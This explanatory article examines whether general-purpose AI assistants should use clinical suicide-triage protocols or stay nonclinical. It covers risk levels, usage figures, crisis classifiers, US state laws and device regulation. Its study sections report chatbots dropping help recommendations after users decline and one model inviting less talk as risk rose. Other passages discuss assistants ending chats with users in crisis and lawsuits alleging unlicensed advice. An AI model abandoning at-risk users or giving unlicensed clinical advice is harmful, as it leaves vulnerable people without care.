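# Should general-purpose AI assistants follow clinical triage protocols or stay nonclinical?

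## What triage, diagnosis and support mean for an AI assistant

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that its developer built for any task and no regulator has approved as a health product. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. People use them to draft letters and fix code, and in the same chats mention that they have stopped sleeping or want to die. A nurse or crisis-line volunteer who heard this would rely on training and often on a written procedure. People disagree about whether an assistant should have such a procedure, and the answer depends on a few clinical terms that are easily confused.

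### One message and four replies

Suppose someone writes to an assistant late in the evening: "I'm so tired. I don't think I can keep doing this." The assistant can't tell from these words alone whether the person has had a bad month at work or has decided to die tonight and felt unable to say so plainly.

**Referral** means telling a person where to find help. An assistant could do this by giving only the number of a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. A warm handoff is a type of referral in which one helper connects the person directly to the next instead of giving out a number. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

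Or the assistant could acknowledge how exhausting this sounds, ask what has been wearing the writer down, and suggest ringing a friend. **Support** here means listening, giving information and helping the person cope, without trying to judge how much danger they are in.

It could also ask directly whether "this" means the job or being alive, whether the writer has thought about suicide, and whether they have a plan and intend to act on it. **Screening** uses standard questions to find people who may be at risk, without diagnosing them. **Triage** uses the answers to judge how urgently a person needs care, and what kind. A triage protocol sets the questions in advance, along with the rules that lead from the answers to a recommendation. For suicide, clinicians often structure their questions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different services a common way to describe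 severity. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a range of risk that runs from wishing to be dead without meaning to act, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to preparation and an attempt.

Finally, the assistant could tell the writer that this sounds like major depression. That is **diagnosis**, a judgement that a person has a specific named condition. It would still be a diagnosis, though a poor one, because it would be based on only two short sentences.

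In practice these acts overlap. "What do you mean by 'this'?" is ordinary conversation. "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" is a screening question, but people with no clinical training ask it too. QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) teaches members of the public to act as gatekeepers, who notice signs of suicide risk, ask about them directly and steer the person towards help. Saltz and Leibowicz report that one of the people they consulted wondered whether chatbots might be gatekeepers of this sort.

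Referral usually involves some triage. An assistant that shows the crisis line to this writer, but not to someone who is tired of a television series, has judged which of them may need it. If it recommends an ambulance now rather than a doctor's appointment next week, it has made a triage decision, even if its developer calls it something else.

Support can also move towards diagnosis when it explains a user's symptoms. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a model reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply offers a breathing exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and mentions 988. It also states that no outside force can insert thoughts, and that stress and anxiety can make normal things feel hostile. Although the reply never uses the word "psychosis",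 it proposes a cause that is milder than the one a psychiatrist would want to rule out first.

### Urgency and the two ways of getting it wrong

The outcome of triage is a **disposition**, meaning what the person should do and how soon. Services define the levels differently, but four are enough for this argument. In the examples below, the same message about being tired could belong at any of the four levels, depending on the person's situation.

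| Level | Disposition | What might lie behind the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-care | A hard stretch at work that ends on Friday; no thoughts of death |
| 2 | An appointment within a week | Weeks of low mood and bad sleep; no thoughts of suicide |
| 3 | Care the same day | Thoughts of suicide, with no plan and no intention of acting |
| 4 | Emergency care now | A plan, and the intention to act on it |

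**Under-triage** means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, such as suggesting an early night to someone at level 4. **Over-triage** is the opposite error, such as sending the overworked person at level 1 to an emergency department. The size of the error also matters, because advice that is off by one level may do little harm but could be fatal if it is off by three.

Over-triage of a sore throat mostly wastes an evening, but in a mental health crisis it can do more harm, because the emergency response may involve the police or a hospital stay against the person's will. People with experience of such crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention is often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of violence from law enforcement, and some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. Someone who expects that response has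 a reason to be vaguer next time, which makes urgency harder to judge.

A disposition can also go out of date quickly because risk rises and falls, sometimes within a single conversation. An answer that put the writer at level 2 at nine o'clock may be wrong by ten.

### How many people this concerns

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained signs of possible psychosis or mania.

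These percentages are small, but they apply to a very large number of users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the suicide figure at more than 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). If the 2025 rates still held, about 1.8 million people would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, and about 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

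Both numbers in that multiplication are uncertain. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. OpenAI warned that its prevalence estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The 0.15% also covers only explicit signs, so it may well leave out someone who writes "I don't think I can keep doing this" and says no more.

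These people are also hard to find because they are rare. If 1,500 of a million weekly users show explicit signs, a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who actually show the signs, would be about 12%. OpenAI acknowledges that its own system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Any response that an assistant attaches to a flag will therefore reach many people who did not need it, so it matters a good deal whether that response is a gentle question or a call to the police.

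Emergencies are a small part of how people use AI for mental health. In a poll of 1,343 US adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, and 30% among people without health insurance, against 14% of the insured. Seven per cent of all adults had used AI to help them decide whether to seek professional mental health care, which is a request for a disposition that the assistant did not prompt. Of those who had consulted AI about their mental health, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the others will not have needed one, but if the assistant misjudged the rest, there may have been nobody in a position to notice.

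Many people also ask chatbots for triage and diagnosis for health in general. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June and found that 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor and 25% use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. An assistant that offers neither triage nor diagnosis has to decline these requests or answer a different question.

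Surveys of how many people use AI for mental health support give quite different figures, depending on how they count. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, turned to it for help with their mental health. The study counted only AI users, which would make the share higher than among all adults. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) cites a study in which about 19% of people aged 12 to 21 said they used a chatbot for mental health advice, often without telling their parents. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports a share of nearly 3% among surveyed adolescents in England, though it was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Differences in age and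 in the wording of the questions probably explain part of the gap between 19% and 3%, and averaging the two would be unwise.

### The parts of an assistant that can act

Several systems work on the same conversation, though people experience them as one assistant. Saltz and Leibowicz sort these systems into a model layer, a product layer and a policy layer, which consists of the company's rules for automated and human review.

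The language model writes the reply, and developers shape what it writes through training. A model could produce any of the four replies to the tired message. Many products also run a crisis classifier, a separate model that scans the conversation for signs of risk but doesn't write to the user. If it finds any, it can trigger a banner with a helpline number, as Anthropic's classifier does in Claude. A product can also move a sensitive conversation to a different model that the developer considers safer, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT.

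A question that looks harmless by itself may mean something else if the same person spoke of despair an hour earlier, or in another chat last week, so some products keep context from earlier messages or chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes on earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only where there is a serious safety concern.

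An AI assistant's response to a user at risk may involve people as well as software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process for adults who have named a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message that gives the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

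An hour is a long time to wait at level 4, and the company may not always keep to it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. ChatGPT has a similar alert for parents of teenage users, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that it had not worked.

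This division of labour makes it harder to say whether an assistant "does triage". A developer could train its model to stay warm and nonclinical while a classifier screens every message and reviewers decide which cases are urgent, so the user would see only support. The division also makes testing harder, because most evaluators reach the model through a developer interface rather than the consumer app. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026 to study how the two differ.

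### What a clinician has that an assistant lacks

A psychiatric nurse given the same two sentences has other sources of information. The nurse can check the person's history for suicide attempts and self-harm, which are the strongest predictors of later suicide. Most AI systems have no access to that record unless the user volunteers it. The nurse can also see that someone has not washed for days, hear that their speech is slurred, or take a pulse if the illness is physical, while a text conversation offers only what the person chooses to type. Finally, the nurse can ask a relative or the family doctor what they have noticed, which clinicians call a collateral report, and can call the next morning to see whether things have changed.

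The largest difference between clinicians and AI assistants is in their power to act. Clinicians have a duty of care, with legal rules on when they must break confidentiality or call for an emergency rescue. They can also work with the person to write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is no substitute for such a plan. When they reviewed the main developers' practices in early 2026, they knew of none that passed self-harm cases to law enforcement or connected users directly with human support. OpenAI later introduced Trusted Contact, which reaches a friend or relative rather than a professional.

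Nobody can predict with any certainty whether a person will attempt suicide or die by it, not even a clinician who has their full record and is in the room with them.

One advantage of an AI assistant is that people confide in it. NPR reported the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had described her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents and closest friend did not know, and neither did her therapist, who needed the information and had the means to act on it. ChatGPT did recommend 988, but it is unclear whether she ever called. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a human who is trained in risk assessment and has the tools to get them into care.

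People disagree about how far an assistant should go in connecting people to care. Some think it should stay nonclinical, offering information, support and referral while leaving risk assessment, diagnosis and treatment to licensed people. Others think it should follow a clinical triage protocol, asking set questions when a message suggests danger and recommending the level of care the answers indicate. A middle position is that the assistant should recognise distress, respond to it openly and refer the person to human help, without diagnosing.

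## The case for staying nonclinical, and the licensing rules behind it

A licence to practise as a psychologist, nurse or social worker permits only certain acts, which make up the profession's **scope of practice**. A clinical social worker, for example, may offer therapy but not prescribe lithium, and an unlicensed person generally may do neither. People who want AI assistants to stay nonclinical start from these rules and argue that clinical acts need safeguards that software doesn't have. Since 2025, several American states have turned some version of this argument into law.

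### The argument step by step

1. Judging how much danger a person is in, deciding what care they need, naming a condition and treating it are all clinical acts.
2. A clinical act can do serious harm, so whoever performs it needs training, supervision, a duty of care and an authority to answer to.
3. A general-purpose assistant has none of these.
4. Clinical questions from an assistant may also lead users to believe that someone has assessed them.
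5. The assistant should therefore offer information, support and referral, and leave the clinical acts to licensed people.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada branch of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) complains of platforms that offered "therapy" "without credentials, oversight, or accountability". Steve Padilla, the California state senator behind two of the bills discussed below, accepts AI as a tool for licensed professionals, but "it cannot be the professional itself", according to a statement from his office.

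Nurses learn in training which unusual answers matter. Under supervision, trainees can take a hard case to someone senior while there is still time to change the plan. Clinicians have a duty of care, so they can't drop a patient because the conversation has become frightening. A board can suspend the licence of a practitioner who keeps making the same dangerous mistake. The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code also allows psychologists to give an opinion on someone's psychological characteristics only after an examination adequate to support it, and a few typed lines would rarely qualify.

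The third step is only partly true. Language models have learned from a great deal of clinical writing, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact has trained reviewers look at some conversations, which is a limited form of supervision. The lack of accountability is clearer. People who believe a chatbot harmed them can sue its developer, but a lawsuit usually follows the harm, can take years, and decides what one company owes one plaintiff. Because no board licenses the model, none can suspend it while investigating a complaint.

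Gatekeeper programmes teach members of the public, such as barbers, to ask people whether they are thinking of suicide. Because the question is not reserved to clinicians, the argument from scope of practice gives no reason why an AI assistant may not ask it. The argument is stronger for the next step, which is turning the answers into a level of risk and a recommendation.

The fourth step is that clinical questions can make an assistant's suggestions look like professional advice. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a clinician-written guide for primary care, warns that patients may take a chatbot's output for professional advice without knowing how good or how biased it is. If an assistant asks six questions in a fixed order and then suggests an appointment next week, the user might conclude that somebody competent had weighed the answers, and put off the call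 they had meant to make that evening. The same suggestion from a friend would carry less authority and do less damage if it was wrong. The worry is plausible, but the guide presents it as a warning, not a measured effect. A fluent, confident reply could also create the same impression without any clinical questions.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025) traces the state's protection of medical titles to 1980 and explains it as a defence against people who exploit the trust that a title carries. Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator, applies similar reasoning to chatbots. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), she says that a person who impersonates a doctor and makes someone ill with bad advice is criminally liable, and that "the same standard should apply to AI chatbots hallucinating medical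 licenses".

The professions also have an interest in the outcome. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes an official aim of "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, alongside protecting patients. A rule can serve both purposes, so this interest doesn't refute the argument, but it does make it reasonable to ask what happens to people who can't reach a licensed provider. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* concedes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that a ban could deny residents a new treatment before anyone has found out whether it is safe and effective.

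### The professional bodies

The American Psychological Association has been the most prominent professional voice on the subject in the United States. The press had reported its warnings by February 2025, and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that the sponsors of Gonzalez's bill cited a newspaper report of them. In November 2025 the association issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps. It told the public not to rely on these products for psychotherapy or psychological treatment, because they lack the evidence and regulation needed to ensure their safety.

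That advice is about using a chatbot in place of a clinician. It offers much less guidance for when no clinician is involved and a user mentions suicide in passing, so both supporters and opponents of a triage protocol can cite it. A supporter would add that a developer could supply the missing evidence and regulation.

Other bodies have sought legislation directly. The California Medical Association and the union SEIU California sponsored the state's law on implied licences, according to the California Legislature's *AB 489* (2025). In Illinois, Kyle Hillman of the social workers' association told Southern Illinois Now that the state's new act was a win for "both public protection and professional integrity".

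### Laws that reserve therapy to licensed people

The act that Hillman welcomed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, took effect in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". A state department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

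The word "improve" could cover almost anything, so the act's reach depends heavily on its exceptions. It exempts religious counselling, peer support by people with lived experience, and self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot has no lived experience, so the peer support exception doesn't fit. It might count as self-help material, though the legislators may have had books and worksheets in mind. A developer who never describes the product as therapy has a fair argument that the act doesn't apply, but the argument is weaker if the assistant says it will assess the user's suicide risk.

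The act also limits how licensed professionals use AI. They may use it for scheduling and, under conditions, for notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". This definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, so it doesn't outlaw a kind reply from ChatGPT. Still, Illinois treats much of what a nonclinical assistant is supposed to do as clinical when it happens in a clinic.

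The Nevada Legislature took a different approach in *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025. The law forbids AI providers to state or imply that a system can provide professional mental health care, or that it is a therapist, a psychiatrist or a doctor. It also forbids them to offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $15,000. As in Illinois, self-help products are allowed if they don't claim to offer professional care.

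A model that learned the language of counselling from its training data, and uses it when a user is upset, was arguably not "specifically programmed" to do so, whereas a developer who adds a clinical protocol has made a deliberate choice. Nevada defines professional care as the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illness by a provider acting within their scope of practice, and a court would have to decide whether that includes sorting people by urgency. Adding a protocol plainly increases the developer's risk.

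The Nevada law also requires a state agency to publish educational materials on finding licensed care and on free or low-cost help in a crisis. The agency must recommend good practice for people who use AI while seeking relief from a mental health condition. Its recommendations may include advice on when to see a professional, so Nevada has left part of the question of how urgently someone needs care to a public document.

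The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) targets false credentials. Since January 2026, it has let the state's licensing boards act against anyone who develops or deploys AI that uses terms implying a health care licence. The law covers a product's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so it applies to the chatbot's replies, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The California Board of Psychology says in its *Legislative Advisory* that even clinical terminology can break the law if it could lead a consumer to believe that the system is acting as a licensed psychologist. A cautious lawyer would therefore cut a sentence like "Your assessment indicates moderate risk" from a chatbot's replies.

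More states joined Illinois and Nevada in 2026, though counts differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app maker's website, describes laws in Rhode Island and Vermont that follow the Illinois model. It omits Colorado and Maine, but covers only laws that Moen could read in an official text. "Ban" overstates Tennessee's law, which took effect in July. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes it as a prohibition on AI systems that present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. According to Moen, Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars their suppliers from selling what users type.

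California, the most populous state, also came close to adopting a therapy ban. Padilla's SB 903 passed the Senate by 40 votes to none and the Assembly by 74 to one, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records. The California Legislature's *SB 903* analysis gives the bill's definition of "triage or screening" as the assessment of a person's concerns and symptoms to determine the urgency, clinical nature or appropriate level of their need for psychotherapy. That definition describes the disputed act quite well. The Illinois and Nevada acts do not mention triage by name, so developers must guess whether it counts as diagnosis, treatment or neither.

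A New York bill, Gonzalez's S7263, would have gone furthest. According to the law firm Dechert, it would have stopped chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already bar unlicensed people from giving. The ban would have covered law and engineering as well as medicine. The bill did not pass, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows it in the Senate Rules Committee from June 2026. Gonzalez introduced another bill on the same subject in August.

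### Laws that require a crisis protocol

While some legislators were keeping chatbots out of mental health care, others, and sometimes the same ones, were requiring them to respond to suicidal users. New York's law on AI companions came first, in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer a companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or self-harm. At a minimum, the system must detect such expressions and refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. Mitrani writes in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that the state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

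California followed in January 2026 with SB 243, another of Padilla's bills. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), operators must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content before they can let a companion chatbot engage with users. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish the protocol's details online. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, using "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* observes that the act contains no guidance on those methods. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

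By mid-2026 about a dozen states had similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve but names only eleven, and reports that all of them require a crisis protocol. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the duty to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to self-harm related to eating disorders. California added to its own rules in September with SB 1119. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a harmed child, or a parent acting for one, sue.

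The two sets of laws are formally compatible. A system can satisfy both California's SB 243 and AB 489 if it detects the word "suicide", shows a helpline number and claims no licence. But detection is a form of screening, however simple the detector. California also requires an evidence-based method for measuring suicidal thoughts, and much of that evidence comes from clinical instruments. Illinois bars therapists from letting AI detect a client's mental state, while New York requires companion apps to detect suicidal thoughts in users who aren't under a therapist's care.

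New York and California also set the same minimum response for everyone. The operator must refer users to a crisis service whether they express a passing wish to be dead or have a plan for tonight, and it need not tell the two apart. In effect, these states require screening followed by one fixed response. This avoids triage errors, but it also gives up any benefit of fitting the response to the user's risk.

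### Which rules reach a general-purpose assistant

Legislators wrote the companion laws with products like Character.AI in mind, where users talk to invented characters, but some of the definitions are broader. California's act covers any system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT with its memory switched on seems to fit. The exemption for productivity tools applies to bots used *only* for customer service, productivity and similar purposes, and people use general-purpose assistants for more than that. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California companion chatbot bill* warns that the act may reach chatbots not designed for purely social use. Inflection AI has published a protocol under the act for its general conversational assistant, Pi.

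New York's test is narrower. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system with all three of these features: it remembers earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users but discusses their feelings only when they raise them may well fall outside the definition. Training it to ask, unprompted, how someone has been coping since last week would move it closer. Making an assistant behave more like a gatekeeper could therefore create a legal duty to have a crisis protocol.

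| Law | In force since | Main duty | Does it reach a general-purpose assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | August 2025 | Leave therapy to licensed people | Unclear; it depends on what counts as offering therapy |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 2025 | Don't claim to provide care or program a system specifically for it | Yes for claims; the programming rule matters more if a developer adds clinical functions |
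| California AB 489 | January 2026 | Don't imply a health care licence | Yes |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Maintain and publish a crisis protocol | Probably, because the definition is broad |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Detect suicidal expressions and refer | Only if the assistant has all three features and no exemption applies |

Courts have yet to settle most of these questions, and older licensing laws may also cover chatbots without the new statutes. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges the unlawful practice of medicine under the state's Medical Practice Act, which applies to "any person" without a licence. The state is seeking an injunction, which the act allows without proof that the conduct injured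 anyone. This lets a regulator hold a company accountable before a patient is harmed, which supporters of the nonclinical view find lacking in ordinary lawsuits.

Developers of general-purpose assistants face similar claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* describes a suit alleging that the company deceived residents about ChatGPT's safety. If claims of unlicensed practice succeed, the safest course for developers will be to have their assistants say less about treatment. If the claims fail, limits on such advice will depend largely on the new state laws.

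### When software becomes a medical device

Licensing law governs who may perform clinical acts, while medical device law covers products, depending mainly on what the maker intends them to do. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for that intention in labels and advertising, but it can also consider the product's design and any uses the maker knows about. Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It also excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions, but that exclusion doesn't cover tools that give recommendations directly to patients.

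The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's intended purpose, and its list of medical purposes includes prediction and prognosis. The regulation doesn't cover general-purpose software, even if people use it in health care, or software for lifestyle and well-being. As adopted, it put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an outside body must assess the software before sale. The class was higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

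In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply a similar test of purpose. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, the regulator, the MHRA, considers what the software does as well as what its maker intends. A program that calculates an individual's risk counts as a medical device, while a leaflet shown on a screen does not.

A general-purpose assistant that chats with an unhappy user is usually outside all three regimes, because its developer sells it for general use rather than for a medical purpose. Adding a triage protocol would put that status at risk. An assistant that takes symptoms, applies clinical rules and recommends a level of care does the same job as a symptom checker, and symptom checkers are already on the European market as medical devices. A disclaimer of medical purpose in the terms of use would be hard to reconcile with a triage feature.

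Developers therefore have a commercial reason to stay nonclinical whether or not it is best for users. Defenders of the view might answer that device law is working as intended, because a company that wants its assistant to triage people can run the trials, submit the evidence and accept monitoring, as makers of other clinical tools do. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* cites a study of AI decision-support tools for mental health in which only seven products met the researchers' criteria and had regulatory clearance. The researchers cautioned that clearance did not show these products to be safe and effective, because few outside studies had tested their clinical usefulness.

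When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device. The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical chatbot that talks like a therapist and is prescribed by a clinician to an adult with major depression. It then asked about variations, such as a version sold without a prescription or one that diagnoses as well as treats. Members thought the technology might improve access to care, but they wanted good clinical evidence, human oversight, and a reliable way to detect and escalate suicidal thoughts. They were more wary of versions that didn't involve a clinician.

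The committee can only advise the FDA, and it was discussing products that companies would sell as treatment. Its discussion gives some support to the nonclinical view, since members wanted safeguards that today's general-purpose assistants mostly lack. It also complicates that view, because the hypothetical chatbot would serve a known patient with a diagnosis and a prescriber it could call, while a general-purpose assistant talks with unknown people who have neither.

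### Can an assistant avoid judging urgency?

Critics object that a nonclinical assistant still performs triage, but without a method anyone could inspect, because its reply implies a level of urgency even when it declines to judge one. Suppose a user at level 4, with a plan and the intention to act on it, receives sympathy and a suggestion to talk to a therapist. Although the reply never mentions risk, it is still a disposition, and the wrong one, because therapists have waiting lists and the user may take the absence of alarm to mean that there is no hurry.

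One answer is that a fixed response differs from a judgement about an individual. A helpline sign by a railway line doesn't assess the people who walk past it. Similarly, an assistant that shows the same crisis information whenever suicide comes up makes no claim about how ill the user is, so it gives no false reassurance. But the comparison is limited, because people don't converse with a sign or expect it to have understood them. The assistant also has to decide when the subject has come up, which is hard if the user has written only "I can't keep doing this."

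A better answer is to let the user apply the rule. The assistant can write: "If you think you might act on these thoughts tonight, call 988 or emergency services now. If not, it would still help to speak to a doctor this week." Health leaflets have used such conditional advice for decades. It conveys urgency without assessing the reader, so it fits the nonclinical view. It also works well for false alarms, because a person whom a crisis classifier flagged by mistake can see that the first sentence doesn't apply and carry on.

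Conditional advice relies on people to judge their own danger when they may be least able to. Someone who is intoxicated, psychotic or determined to die may read "if you think you might act" and decide it doesn't apply to them. A clinician would ask follow-up questions and weigh the answers. The objection succeeds against an assistant that says nothing about urgency, but it is weaker against one that explains urgency to everyone. In that case, it depends on evidence about whether individual questions would judge people's danger better than they judge it themselves, and whether an assistant would ask those questions well enough.

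### When the assistant ends the conversation

A second objection is that an assistant that refuses to discuss suicide may leave the user alone in a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending the chat when the system could have helped in effect deserts the person, and that this may be a harm in itself. It would probably most hurt people with few alternatives, such as the uninsured adults who so often reported turning to AI in KFF's poll.

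Scope of practice also counts against abandonment. Clinicians who discover that a case is beyond their competence are supposed to find someone who can take over and, if the danger is immediate, to stay until that person arrives. A developer who adopts the limits on what clinicians may do but not this duty is following only the convenient part of the rule.

Defenders can reply that the nonclinical view doesn't require the assistant to end the conversation. The assistant can keep offering support and repeating the referral without making an assessment. This seems to be a correct reading of the view, but it is harder to follow in practice. After an hour of supportive conversation, the user has revealed a great deal about their state, and it would be strange for the assistant to ignore this.

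State laws are inconsistent about whether a chatbot should continue a conversation once a user mentions suicide. California's SB 243 requires operators to report their protocols for prohibiting a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". An operator could reasonably take this as a reason to end any discussion of suicide, and Inflection's protocol allows Pi to pause the conversation temporarily. Oregon's law, which takes effect in January 2027, assumes that some users will keep talking about suicide after a referral. According to AlgeriaTech, it requires operators to disclose how clinical best practice informs what the chatbot does next. An operator whose assistant ends the chat at the first mention of suicide would have little to disclose, while an assistant that continues will need some clinical guidance on how to do so.

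## The case for following a clinical triage protocol

Supporters of a triage protocol want clinicians to write that guidance down, because assistants that improvise can respond very differently to users in the same danger. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

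All 17 chatbots recommended outside help at the start, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely after that. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually still made it after the tenth. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe but rarely mentioned outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the subject changed. The chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies, and in 173 of those they asked what was stopping the user.

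The number of times a chatbot refused before giving up depended far more on which chatbot it was than on the user's danger, which a clinician would expect to matter most. Chatbots refused users who had disclosed an intention to act only 1.26 more times, on average, than users who had only wished to be dead, though they were much more likely to bring up help again with the first group after the change of subject. In all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues compared two versions, the newer one gave up sooner, and they could not tell why from their data. They tested the chatbots through developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

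In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite clients to keep talking as they revealed more risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. This is the opposite of good clinical practice. The clients were played by 43 therapists and trainees. The result may not carry over to commercial assistants, but a protocol that required the model to keep inviting clients to talk would have given its developers a rule to test it against.

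### Every reply implies a level of urgency

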